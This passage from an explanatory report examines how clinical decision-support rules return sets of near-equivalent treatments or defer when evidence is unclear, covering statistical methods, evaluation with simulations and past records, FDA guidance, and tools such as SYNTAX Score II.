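A eliminates D because it helps 10 more patients and causes serious side effects in only 2 more. A and B are too similar to eliminate each other. C helps 8 fewer patients than A but spares 12 from side effects, so it stays. The rule therefore returns A, B and C.

With two outcomes, at least one treatment always survives. A treatment that eliminates another gains at least one threshold on one outcome and loses less than one threshold on the other, so it has a higher total of Y/Δ_Y + Z/Δ_Z. No treatment can therefore eliminate the one with the highest total. With three outcomes, treatments can eliminate each other in a circle. If B is 3 points better than A on the first outcome and 1.5 points worse on the other two, B eliminates A. C can eliminate B in the same way with a 3-point advantage on the second outcome,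 and A can eliminate C with one on the third, which would leave an empty set.

Laber and colleagues tried the two-treatment rule on data from CATIE, a trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. In 295 patients who had stopped an earlier drug because of side effects, one analysis compared olanzapine, which is effective but causes weight gain, with three other drugs grouped as a single option. The outcomes were symptoms and body mass index, both measured in percentiles, with a threshold of 5 points. For a typical patient, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better on symptoms and 8 points worse on body mass index. The rule returned both options for every patient.

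But the rule treats these estimates as exact. Their standard errors give intervals of about −0.1 to 13.2 for the benefit on symptoms and 5.3 to 10.6 for the harm on body mass index. The harm is clearly worth avoiding, but the benefit may be below 5 points, in which case the rule should have returned only the other drugs.

A second analysis covered 56 patients whose earlier drug had not worked well enough. The rule returned clozapine alone for most of them, but returned both options for roughly the leanest quarter, for whom the model predicted a worthwhile increase in body mass index. The difference between lean and heavier patients had a p-value of 0.27, so this boundary could easily be noise. A third example used depression and physical functioning as outcomes for 336 patients with chronic depression who had taken nefazodone alone or with CBT. The rule returned the combination for most patients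 and nefazodone alone for only five.

The usual alternative is to combine the outcomes into a single score with fixed weights. Laber and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations. When the treatments had worthwhile effects in opposite directions for at least 45% of patients, a combined score with slightly wrong weights could do almost as badly as always choosing the worst treatment in the set. When 80% of patients had one best treatment, even the worst choice from each set did better than a clinician who chose correctly from the full list 75% of the time. The simulated outcomes contained no random error, so these results show how useful elimination is when the treatment effects are known exactly, which they never are in practice.

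### Near-equivalent choices over a series of decisions

Doctors in intensive care may adjust a patient's treatment every few hours, and a choice that does little harm once may do a lot if they repeat it. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with reinforcement learning, which uses recorded sequences of decisions to estimate how each choice affects the eventual outcome.

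Let V*(s) be the best average outcome achievable for a patient in state s, and Q*(s, a) the average outcome if the patient receives treatment a now and the best treatment at every later decision. An obvious rule keeps every treatment for which

Q*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s).

If ζ (zeta) is 0.05, each treatment in the set preserves at least 95% of the best outcome, provided that every later choice is the best one. But clinicians using the tool will also choose from later sets that contain slightly worse treatments.

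Suppose a patient needs 18 decisions, one every four hours for three days, and each time an alternative lowers the chance of survival by a relative 2%. The obvious rule allows the alternative every time. A patient who always receives it has 0.98¹⁸, or about 70%, of the best achievable chance of survival, rather than the intended 95%.

Tang and colleagues instead judge each treatment by the worst outcome that could follow if every later choice also came from the returned sets. Their "near-greedy" rule is

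keep a if Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s),

where Q^π(s, a) is that worst-case average. In the example, the alternative preserves 98% of the best chance at the last decision and 96% at the one before, so the rule keeps it both times. One decision earlier it would preserve only 94%, so the rule removes it there and at all earlier decisions. A more conservative version, which assumes that later choices always lose the full 5%, allows the alternative only at the last decision. Both versions use up the allowance at the end because they work backwards, even if a clinician would have more reason to want a choice on the first day.

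Tang and colleagues learn the sets from records by first estimating V*, then repeatedly updating each treatment's value using the worst treatment in the next state's current set. They prove that these updates reach a unique answer if patients never return to an earlier state and no outcome has a negative score, but their clinical example met neither condition.

That example used records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tang and colleagues sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states and defined 25 treatments by combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. With ζ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one treatment in their set. Many sets contained treatments with similar amounts of fluid, as one would expect if small changes in volume matter little.

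Healthier patients had larger sets on average. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable, but their scoring probably also contributed to the difference. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, so a patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of about 90. The 5% allowance is therefore 4.5, or 2.25 percentage points of survival. For a patient with a 60% chance, the value is 20 and the allowance is half a percentage point, and at a 50% chance the allowance is zero.

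In some states, the method classed very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as near-equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues think these patients may have been so ill that both approaches had similar results. But doctors usually give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so unmeasured confounding could hide a real benefit. The method also compares estimates without uncertainty intervals, so it can't distinguish near-equivalent treatments from those the data can't rank.

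Tang and colleagues used two methods to estimate outcomes from the old records. The sets scored 84.3 and 89.7, about 8% and 3% below the scores of 91.6 and 92.2 for always naming the estimated best treatment. However, the researchers warn that such estimates have serious limitations.

### Keeping every treatment that the data cannot rule out

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues' greatest-lower-bound method does use intervals. It starts with an interval for the average outcome on each treatment among patients like the one in question. It then finds the treatment whose interval has the highest lower end, and keeps every treatment whose upper end reaches at least that far. If ℓ(x, a) and u(x, a) are the lower and upper ends for treatment a, the set is

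C(x) = {a : u(x, a) ≥ max ℓ(x, a′)},

where the maximum is over all treatments a′. Suppose four treatments have independent estimates, each with a standard error of 2 points:

| Treatment | Estimated patients helped, per 100 | 95% interval | Upper end at least 56.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 56.1 to 63.9 | yes |
| B | 57 | 53.1 to 60.9 | yes |
| C | 54 | 50.1 to 57.9 | yes |
| D | 49 | 45.1 to 52.9 | no |

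The highest lower end is A's, at 56.1, so the method removes D and returns A, B and C.

Requiring separate 95% intervals keeps C even though a direct comparison shows that A is significantly better. Each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates differ by 2 × 1.96 × 2 = 7.8 points. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, so a gap of only 1.96 × 2.83 = 5.5 points is significant at the 5% level in a direct test. The 6-point difference between A and C falls between these two thresholds. Requiring separate intervals is like testing each difference at about the 0.6% level. When the standard errors are equal, designers could match the direct test by using 83% intervals.

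Some of this caution is useful when there are several treatments. If all four were truly equal, testing each pair directly would find at least one significant difference about 20% of the time, but at least one pair of 95% intervals would fail to overlap only about 3% of the time. Comparing separate intervals is therefore less likely to remove a treatment by chance, but it more often keeps treatments that a direct test would exclude.

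Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that, for each kind of patient, the set contains a best treatment with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. The method can exclude the best treatment only if the upper end of that treatment's interval is too low or the lower end of the benchmark's interval is too high. For treatments chosen in advance, each error has at most a 2.5% chance, so the total is at most 5%. But the method picks the treatment with the highest lower end as the benchmark. With four equally good treatments, the chance that the highest lower end exceeds the true value is 1 − 0.975⁴, or almost 10%. The researchers therefore suggest that designers may need to choose the benchmark using separate patients.

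The guarantee also requires trustworthy intervals for each kind of patient, which few methods provide, and no hidden confounding. Like the rule that only requires an interval to exclude zero, the method does not set a smallest worthwhile difference, so with enough data it would remove a treatment that is barely worse than another. Designers could prevent this by removing a treatment only if the upper end of its interval falls below the benchmark by more than the smallest worthwhile difference.

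### Conformal sets and added randomness

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues' other method adapts conformal prediction, a way of turning a model's single answers into sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. In ordinary use, the designer needs examples with known answers. A program that identifies birds, for instance, can be checked on photographs of known species. But nobody knows which treatment would have been best for each past patient, so the method uses estimated answers. It has four steps:

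1. In one group of patients, train any treatment rule. The treatment it would choose for a patient becomes that patient's estimated label.
2. In another group, train a model to predict the average outcome on each treatment. Score each treatment by subtracting its predicted outcome from the highest prediction among the other treatments.
3. In the remaining patients, calculate the score of each patient's estimated label, and set a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. With 99 patients, it is the 90th-lowest score.
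4. For a new patient, return every treatment whose score is at or below the threshold.

With the predictions used above, A scores 57 − 60 = −3, B scores 60 − 57 = 3, C scores 6 and D scores 11. With a threshold of 4, the system would return A and B.

If the rule from step 1 always chooses the treatment with the highest prediction, none of the scores in step 3 is above zero, so the threshold can't be either. Unless predictions are tied, the method then returns at most one treatment, however uncertain the predictions are. In effect, the size of the sets depends on how much the rule and the prediction model disagree. As with the candidate rules described earlier, the two may agree only because both leave out the same characteristic. The set can also be empty if the top treatment's lead is too small to meet a negative threshold. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues suggest treating an empty set as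 deferral of the whole choice.

To make the method more cautious, they replace some estimated labels with treatments drawn at random. Each label has a probability r of replacement. Random treatments usually have higher scores, so they raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. Suppose that every patient in step 3 has the predictions above and A as the estimated label. With a large number of patients, the results would be:

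| Randomness level r | Labels that are still A | Threshold | Returned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.5% | −3 | A |
| 0.15 | 88.75% | 3 | A, B |
| 0.3 | 77.5% | 6 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11 | A, B, C, D |

The patients and predictions are identical in every row, so only the designer's choice of r determines whether the tool names A or returns all four treatments.

Coverage is the chance that the set includes at least one best treatment. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, coverage reaches the intended level whenever r is high enough. One assumption is that random treatments tend to score higher than both the estimated labels and the truly best treatments. How high r must be depends on how the truly best treatments score, which nobody knows, so a designer who chooses r = 0.1 can't tell whether it guarantees 90% coverage. Setting r to 1 would guarantee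 it under the same assumptions, but the set in the example would then include all four treatments.

Coverage would also hold without randomness if the prediction model ranked the treatments correctly for every patient, but then the tool could just name the top one. In practice, the researchers recommend choosing r by set-policy value, the average outcome expected when somebody chooses from the returned sets. This may produce useful sets, but it doesn't restore the coverage guarantee.

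A coverage guarantee has two limits. It applies on average over all patients, so 90% coverage could mean 100% for four-fifths of them and 50% for the rest. It also doesn't ensure that the returned set is useful, because a rule that always returned every treatment would have perfect coverage without helping anyone choose.

### What a returned set means

Different evidence can produce the same set of treatments. In the four-treatment example, the difference between A and B is 3 points (−2.5 to 8.5), so A might be much better. If a larger study estimated 60 for A and 59.5 for B, each with a standard error of 0.5, the greatest-lower-bound method would again keep both. But the difference would be 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9), making them near-equivalent at a threshold of 3.

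Laber and colleagues explicitly separate sets that reflect a conflict between outcomes from sets that reflect insufficient evidence about one outcome. Their own rule doesn't fully separate the reasons, though, because it returns both treatments when they differ little on either outcome as well as when each is better on one. A tool should therefore state why each treatment is in the set, for example:

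| Evidence | What the output could say |
|---|---|
| The interval for the difference stays within the smallest worthwhile difference | "A and B work about equally well. Choose by side effects, cost or convenience." |
| The interval allows a worthwhile difference in either direction | "We cannot tell whether A or C is better." |
| Each treatment is better on a different outcome | "A helps more patients, but C causes fewer serious side effects." |

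To calculate these labels, a system needs intervals for the differences between treatments, not just for each treatment alone. One label may not fit a whole set of treatments. If A, B and C are known to help 60, 58 and 56 patients in 100, and the smallest worthwhile difference is 3 in 100, then A is near-equivalent to B, and B to C, but A is better than C by a worthwhile amount.

If a tool sorts an unresolved set from highest to lowest estimate, clinicians may read the order as a ranking. Listing the options alphabetically, with a note that the order has no meaning, avoids this.

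### One recommendation or a list under US rules

In the United States, the form of a tool's output can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists them: the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must work with medical information, support or provide recommendations, and let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations.

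King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* explains that, under the agency's 2022 guidance, software failed the third criterion if it gave one recommended option rather than several. The law firm argued that this went beyond the statute, which mentions only supporting or providing recommendations. Another firm, Frier Levitt, reports the common criticism that developers had to add artificial choices where guidelines recommended a single best course.

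The FDA revised the guidance, which is not legally binding, on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. According to the FDA's slides from a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a list of treatment options still meets the third criterion, whether or not it is prioritised, but a specific treatment output or directive still fails it. However, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements.

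Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has changed how it plans to enforce the law, but not how it interprets it. Both Covington and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) note that the guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate". One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Several antibiotics may suit the same infection, but the example doesn't explain how a developer would establish that only one was appropriate.

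A set-valued rule fits this policy fairly well. It returns a list when several treatments remain, and when it has ruled out all but one, the developer can argue that only one is appropriate. That argument is weaker for a tool that names the treatment with the best estimated outcome when the comparison is unresolved, because the other treatments may be just as suitable. In a related example, the FDA allows diagnostic software to give several possible diagnoses, or a single one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

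But a prioritised list also meets the third criterion, so a developer can satisfy it by ranking ten treatments that the evidence can't distinguish. The fourth criterion offers some protection against this. The FDA recommends that, to meet it, the output include relevant patient-specific information and other "knowns/unknowns", which could include a statement that the data don't support the order.

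## How can such a rule be tested when nobody knows the best treatment?

When a tool that reads eye photographs defers a case to a doctor, researchers can later find out whether the patient had glaucoma, and so whether the doctor was right and whether the tool would have been. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana et al., 2024) uses the correct answers to score every deferred case. The human and the model each get 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model's score is subtracted from the human's. A result of 1 means deferring prevented a mistake, and −1 means it caused one.

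Nobody can calculate this score for a choice between treatments. If a tool abstains and the patient recovers on treatment B, which the doctor chose, the patient might have recovered on A too. Abstaining can also be right even when A would have saved a particular patient, because the data available at the time couldn't show which treatment was better. Researchers therefore have to judge a rule by its average results, or test it on artificial cases whose answers they know.

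### What to measure

A designer can improve almost any single measure by making the tool worse in some other way. The deferral rate is the share of patients for whom the tool names no single treatment, and regret on decided cases is the average outcome lost among the others. Suppose one rule defers 10% of patients and loses an average of 0.5 points on the rest, while another defers 60% and loses only 0.2. If deferred patients lose 1 point on average, the second rule loses more overall (0.68 points per patient, against 0.55 for the first), even though it looks better on decided cases because it decides so few.

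Set-valued rules need further measures. Coverage, as before, is the chance that the set includes at least one best treatment. (Papers on deferral also use the word for the share of cases a tool decides.) Strict coverage requires the set to include every best treatment, and an exact match requires it to include all of them and nothing else. Researchers can calculate these measures only when they know the best treatments, which in practice means in simulations.

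Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues define set-policy value, the average outcome when clinicians choose from the returned sets, as the mean over patients of

Σ δ(a) × μ(x, a), summed over the treatments a in C(x),

where μ(x, a) is the average outcome on treatment a for patients like this one, and δ(a) is the chance that the clinician picks it. Since nobody knows δ in advance, they suggest two stand-ins. The uniform version assumes that clinicians pick at random from the set. The propensity version assumes that they keep their old habits, so that a treatment they used to prescribe twice as often as another is still twice as likely.

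The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose treatments A, B, C and D help 60, 59, 45 and 40 patients in 100, as in the earlier example, and the tool returns A, B and C:

| How clinicians choose from the set | Patients helped, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Always the best treatment | 60 |
| At random | 54.7 |
| By habit, having prescribed A to 20%, B to 10%, C to 60% and D to 10% | 49.9 |
| Always the worst treatment | 45 |

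Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that the uniform value is a lower limit on the true value if clinicians choose at least as well as chance from every set. In the third row, clinicians choose worse than chance from at least one set, so the result doesn't apply.

Both versions also assume that clinicians choose without any useful knowledge beyond the patient's recorded characteristics. On that assumption, no set can score higher than its best treatment would alone. Set-policy value therefore can't measure the main benefit of offering a choice, which is that the patient's wishes or the clinician's knowledge might lead to a better decision.

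### Simulations with known answers

Simulation is the weakest kind of test, because the researchers invent the effects, but only in a simulation do they know the right answer for every patient. In May 2026, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients for training and 5,000 for testing, with four treatments. For about 64% of patients, treatments 1 and 2 were exactly equal and better than the others by 2 units. For the rest, treatment 3 was better by 3 units. These are some of the results:

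| Rule | Coverage | Exact match, tied patients | Exact match, other patients | Mean set size | Uniform set-policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice, causal forest | 96% | 0% | 99% | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| Conformal sets from that rule, no added randomness | 97% | 70% | 99% | 1.49 | 2.28 |
| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 97% | 81% | 100% | 1.62 | 2.27 |
| Greatest lower bound, forest | 100% | 31% | 18% | 2.64 | 1.51 |
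| Single choice, simple linear model | 35% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Conformal sets from that linear rule | 100% | 0% | 29% | 3.45 | 1.24 |

The causal forest, a method that estimates effects by averaging many decision trees, names a single treatment for every patient. It can't return a tied pair, but its 96% coverage doesn't show this, because naming either of two equal treatments counts as a success. The last rule in the table has perfect coverage, but it returns an average of 3.45 of the four treatments. A clinician who picked at random from its sets would get 1.24, not much more than the roughly 0.91 from picking at random among all four. A rule can therefore have high coverage even if it ranks treatments prematurely or returns nearly all of them.

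Strict coverage would expose only the first fault. Set-policy value exposes only the second, and it gives its highest score here to the rule that never reveals a tie. Exact match exposes both, but it is harsh because it scores a set with one harmless extra treatment no better than a set with only the worst one. A more useful version would accept any treatment within the smallest worthwhile difference of the best.

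In the next simulation, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues divided the patients into four regions, two with a tied pair and two with a single best treatment. The greatest-lower-bound rule with a linear model, which had looked best in the previous simulation, again had 97% coverage. But among patients with a single best treatment, its rate of exact matches fell from 100% to 11% in one region and 6% in the other. The researchers think the linear model probably missed the new pattern. Conformal sets based on the causal forest, with 15% of the labels replaced at random, matched exactly for at least 92% of patients in every region.

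Both simulations were far easier than medicine. The random noise in outcomes had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the treatments either tied exactly or differed by at least 20 times that amount. In medicine, a 3-percentage-point difference in an outcome that half of patients achieve is only 0.06 standard deviations. The simulations therefore test whether a method can recognise a tie when the data are excellent, but they include almost no comparisons that the data cannot resolve.

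### Estimating results from past records

Past records contain real outcomes, but doctors didn't choose the treatments at random. Suppose a hospital's records look like this:

| Patients | Received A | Recovered on A | Received B | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severely ill | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| 100 mildly ill | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 60 (75%) |

Overall, 48% of patients on A recovered and 66% of those on B, although A did better in both groups. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each patient in proportion to how unusual the treatment was. A severely ill patient had an 80% chance of receiving A, so each one on A counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. A mildly ill patient had a 20% chance, so each one on A counts as 5. The estimate for a rule that gives everyone A is

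(32 × 1.25 + 16 × 5) / 200 = 60%.

The same calculation gives 52.5% for B.

Gutman and colleagues value a rule that sometimes defers by assuming that deferred patients receive the care they would have had anyway. If a rule names A for severely ill patients and defers the mildly ill, 76 of whom recovered under their doctors' own choices, the estimate is (32 × 1.25 + 76) / 200 = 58%, compared with 57% for current practice. The same assumption applies in the propensity version of set-policy value when a set contains every treatment, so a tool that always defers gets the same score as current practice.

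Doubly robust estimators add a model of outcomes. They begin with the model's prediction m(x) for the treatment the rule names, then correct it using patients who really received that treatment. For a patient with outcome y who had probability e(x) of receiving it, the contribution is

m(x) + (y − m(x)) / e(x),

and for everyone else it is just m(x). Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 50% of severely ill patients recover on A, but correctly predicts 80% for the others. The predictions average 65%. Among the 80 severely ill patients on A, the model expected 40 recoveries and there were 32. The 8 missing recoveries count as 8 × 1.25 = 10, which lowers the estimate by 5 points to the correct 60%.

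The method also works if the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong. If an analyst thought that severely ill patients had only a 50% chance of receiving A, weighting alone would give 72%. But a correct outcome model's errors average zero at each level of severity, so reweighting them leaves the doubly robust estimate at 60%. If both the model and the weights are wrong, the doubly robust estimate is 57%. Neither method corrects for hidden confounding. If nobody had recorded severity, every patient would seem to have had a 50% chance of each treatment, and weighting would return the misleading 48% and 66%.

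Gutman and colleagues suggest checking the estimators before relying on them. The analyst keeps the real patients and the treatments they received but simulates their outcomes, so the true value of every rule is known. The simulated outcomes should vary about as much as the real ones, and the treatment effects should be clinically plausible. In a study of diuretic doses for hospital patients with heart failure and kidney injury, the doubly robust estimates were all within about 0.03 of the true values, on a scale where lower was better. Weighting alone was usually close too, but for a rule that followed the majority vote of several models, it gave −0.80 when the true value was −0.34. This error made the rule look better than the best possible rule, whose true value was −0.52.

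With the real outcomes, their best model appeared to roughly double the recovery of kidney function, from 22% of the lost function under current care to 46%. But lowering the dose for every patient gave a recovery of 38%, which was not significantly different statistically from the model's result. Comparing the model only with current care would have made personalisation look much more valuable than it was. Lowering everyone's dose wasn't good enough either, because it did worse than current care on a second outcome, return to hospital within 30 days.

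### When the records contain too few matching patients

When a few patients have large weights, the estimate depends mostly on them. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight, is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision. In the example above, the 100 patients on A have an effective sample size of 64.

A rule that covers a series of decisions is much harder to test this way, because the weights multiply. If doctors agreed with a rule half the time at each of 18 decisions, only about one patient in 262,000 would have been treated as it recommends throughout. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested policies on 500 patients, and for one learned policy the effective sample size was 1, meaning that a single patient carried almost all the weight.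 The paper therefore doesn't interpret its retrospective values as treatment effects or changes in mortality. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, the effective sample size was about 94 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.2%, compared with a commonly recommended minimum of 10%.

Other estimators can use more of the data by modeling outcomes, but their results depend on the model wherever there are few patients. Gutman and colleagues instead defer a patient when similar patients nearly always received the same treatment. This removed 69 of their 530 test cases.

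### Fertility and trauma records

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also applied their methods to two real datasets. The first covered 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation for in-vitro fertilisation, with six dose levels of the stimulating hormone. The outcome was the number of follicles, the sacs in which eggs develop. Most patients' sets contained several doses. When the researchers reduced the added randomness in the conformal method from 0.6 to 0, the sets lost the high doses but kept the middle ones.

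A clinician could then choose the lowest dose in each set. According to the estimates, this would reduce levels of estradiol, a hormone linked to dangerous overstimulation of the ovaries, but also produce slightly fewer follicles. The records used here don't show whether the lower doses would lead to fewer cases of overstimulation or as many births. Hidden confounding could also make high doses look less effective than they are, because doctors tend to give them to patients they expect to respond poorly.

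The second dataset had 32,480 training records of accident victims. The treatment choice was whether to give a massive blood transfusion, and the outcome was survival. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues selected the greatest-lower-bound rule with a linear model, which deferred the decision for 15% of 6,679 new patients. The new records contained neither treatments nor outcomes, so this figure does not measure the tool's accuracy. In the training records, all the methods had estimated values close to that of the doctors' decisions. Nobody treated a patient according to either set of recommendations, so neither study shows that the tools would improve outcomes.

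### Replaying a randomised trial

In a randomised trial, chance decided who received each treatment, so the weights are known and hidden confounding can't bias them. Testing a rule on patients from trial centres that supplied no training data, as Bouvier and colleagues did, is therefore stronger than testing it on hospital records. The test is still imprecise. Suppose a trial has 4,360 patients per arm and a rule recommends A to a fifth of them and B to the rest. The rule differs from giving everyone B only for that fifth, so the comparison depends on 872 patients per arm, and the estimated effect is uncertain by about 4.7 points either side.

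Another weakness of trials for testing deferral is that they don't record which treatment the clinician would have chosen, because treatment is assigned at random. Sawarni and colleagues value an abstention as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a bonus, and investigators can estimate the average from trial data but not the bonus. Hospital records show what clinicians chose, but comparisons based on them may be confounded. Investigators could learn clinicians' choices without this confounding by asking each clinician to write down a preferred treatment before the random assignment. They could then estimate how patients would have done if the tool had deferred to that preference.

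### Trying the tool in a clinic

A silent trial runs a tool on new patients as they arrive but hides its output from clinicians. *AI as an intervention* recommends this, along with estimates from past records, before an expensive randomised trial. A silent trial can reveal faults that tests on old data miss. In *The silent trial*, a model for telling infants with blocked kidneys from other infants scored 0.90 on old data but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

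Running a treatment tool silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, shows how often it defers on real patients and whether the data it needs arrive before the decision. Researchers can also check whether clinicians disagree with one another more about deferred patients than about the rest, which would suggest that the deferrals reflect real uncertainty. But silent running can't show how patients would have fared on treatments they didn't receive, or how clinicians would react to a deferral.

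Once a tool is in use, Palomba and colleagues suggest comparing cases just either side of the deferral threshold. If a tool defers when its uncertainty score reaches 40, patients who score 39 and 41 should be very similar, but the tool defers only for those who score 41. A sudden change in results at 40 is probably due to the deferral. Palomba and colleagues measure whether answers were correct, but researchers studying treatments could measure recovery instead. The comparison applies only to patients close to the threshold, and there are few of them.

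Gutman and colleagues say the ultimate test is a clinical trial in which recommendations are available for some patients and not for others. Such a trial measures the effect of the whole tool. To measure the bonus p for abstaining, investigators would instead enroll only patients for whom the tool abstains and randomly show their clinicians either the abstention or the treatment with the higher estimate.

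The trial might have to be very large. In the earlier example of treatments that differ by 8 points, clinicians who choose correctly 60% of the time gain only 0.8 points over a coin toss. If the treatment with the higher estimate is the better one no more than half the time, detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 61,000 patients per arm. A more practical trial could measure whether patients received the treatment that suited their stated preferences, and how much of the clinician's time the choice took.

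### A minimum set of test cases

Any rule for abstaining should at least face three kinds of comparison before it reaches a clinic.

| Test case | Where to find it | Correct output | Fault it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | Simulated equal treatments, or trials whose interval stays within the smallest worthwhile difference | Both treatments, labelled near-equivalent | Premature ranking |
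| Clear difference | Trials whose interval lies wholly beyond that difference | The better treatment | Needless abstention |
| Unresolved comparison | Small random samples from a trial with a clear difference | Both treatments, labelled unresolved | Guessing, or mistaking lack of data for a tie |

The third kind is easy to make. Suppose a trial with 5,000 patients per arm finds treatment A better than treatment B by 6 points (interval 4 to 8). A researcher can draw many random samples of 150 patients per arm and give the tool one at a time, withholding the full trial's result to use as the answer. In about two-thirds of the samples, the interval will include differences of more than 3 points in favor of either treatment. A rule that always named the treatment with the higher estimate would choose B, the worse treatment, in about 22% of these unresolved samples.

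A rule that always names one treatment fails the first and third tests, and one that always returns both fails the second. Requiring the label as well catches a tool that abstains for the wrong reason. The scores should stay separate, because a tool that never abstains would get a high average if the treatments clearly differed in 90% of the test cases. With 100 cases of each kind, a score of 80% would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The cases also need to resemble the patients the tool is intended for, since passing the tests with blood-pressure drugs is weak evidence that a tool would pass them with cancer treatments.

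### New hospitals and reused test data

A rule that passes at one hospital may fail at another where patients are sicker or doctors record different things. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends silent running partly because it reflects the real mix of cases. Holding out whole hospitals during development is an easier first check than splitting each hospital's patients at random. A sharp rise in the deferral rate at a new site is a warning, but a steady rate doesn't prove the tool is safe, because it may give wrong answers with high confidence for unfamiliar patients.

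Set-policy value can also change even if the treatments work as well as before. If clinicians at a second hospital have different prescribing habits, they will choose differently from the same sets, so a value estimated from the first hospital's prescribing won't apply there.

Choosing an uncertainty threshold can bias the estimate of how well the rule works. Gutman and colleagues advise trying several thresholds to see how many patients each one defers and how well the others do. If a designer compares five equally good thresholds and reports the best score, the winner's curse inflates it by as much as 2.3 points on average when each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The excess is smaller when the thresholds share most of their patients, as they usually do. Choosing the threshold on one group of patients and estimating its value on another avoids this bias. In the trauma study,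 Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues chose among methods using the same records that supplied the estimated values. Those values were all similar, so the bias is probably small, but there is also little evidence that the chosen method was best.

Testing has to continue after a tool is in use. This gets harder if doctors follow the tool's recommendations, because new records then contain few patients who received the other treatments.

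## What do existing treatment-selection tools do when the options are close?

Some tools that compare treatments for individual patients have a middle zone in which they rank neither option first, while others rank the options no matter how close they are.

| Tool | Choice | Output when options are close | What counts as close |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTAX Score II | Stents or bypass surgery for narrowed heart arteries | Either treatment | Predicted death rates that do not differ significantly |
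| SYNTAX Score II 2020, with a later cut-off | The same | Either treatment | Predicted deaths with stents less than 4.5 points higher |
| PREDICT, as used in Cambridge | Chemotherapy or none after breast cancer surgery | Discussion with the patient | A predicted survival gain of 3 to 5 points |
| PETRUSHKA | Antidepressants | Three drugs, ranked | No test for closeness |
| Aifred | Antidepressants | A ranked list | No test for closeness |
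| Veterans Health Administration rule | Psychotherapy, antidepressants or both | No preference | No detectable link between treatment and outcome |

### Stents or surgery

Bypass surgery routes blood around narrowed heart arteries, while stents hold the arteries open from inside. The SYNTAX trial randomly assigned 1,800 patients with complex disease to one or the other. *Anatomical and clinical characteristics to guide decision making* (2013), funded by the stents' maker, Boston Scientific, used the trial's results to build SYNTAX Score II. The score combines the complexity and location of the narrowings with six other characteristics, including age, kidney function and lung disease, to predict a patient's chance of dying within four years after each treatment.

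The score favours surgery if the predicted death rate with stents is significantly higher, and stents if it is significantly lower. Otherwise it returns "equipoise", meaning either treatment is acceptable. The term here describes the model's predictions, not disagreement among experts. Because this interval rule only requires the interval to exclude zero, "equipoise" covers both treatments that are nearly equivalent and comparisons that are too uncertain to settle.

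Sotomi and colleagues (2016), in *Tools and Techniques*, give the example of a 73-year-old man whose predicted risk of death is 5.5% with stents and 9.5% with surgery. The score labels this equipoise, although many patients would care about a 4-point difference in their risk of dying. If the same man also had chronic lung disease, the predictions would be 7.4% and 24.8%, and the score would favour stents.

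A later trial, EXCEL, allowed a test of all three outputs. It randomly assigned 1,905 patients with disease of the left main artery to stents or surgery, whatever their scores. *Impact of non-respect of SYNTAX score II recommendation for surgery* reports the scores of 1,807 of them, which researchers calculated afterwards, and the death rates by the treatment each patient actually had:

| Output of the score | Patients | Died within four years, stents | Died within four years, surgery |
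|---|---|---|---|
| Either treatment | 1,306 (72.3%) | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| Surgery only | 159 (8.8%) | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Stents only | 342 (18.9%) | 13.6% | 7.8% |

The researchers concluded that death rates in the middle zone were equivalent because the difference had a p-value of 0.37. But if the two groups were about equal in size, the 1.5-point difference has an interval of roughly −1.5 to 4.5 points. At the 3-point threshold used earlier, this interval rules out a worthwhile advantage for stents but not for surgery.

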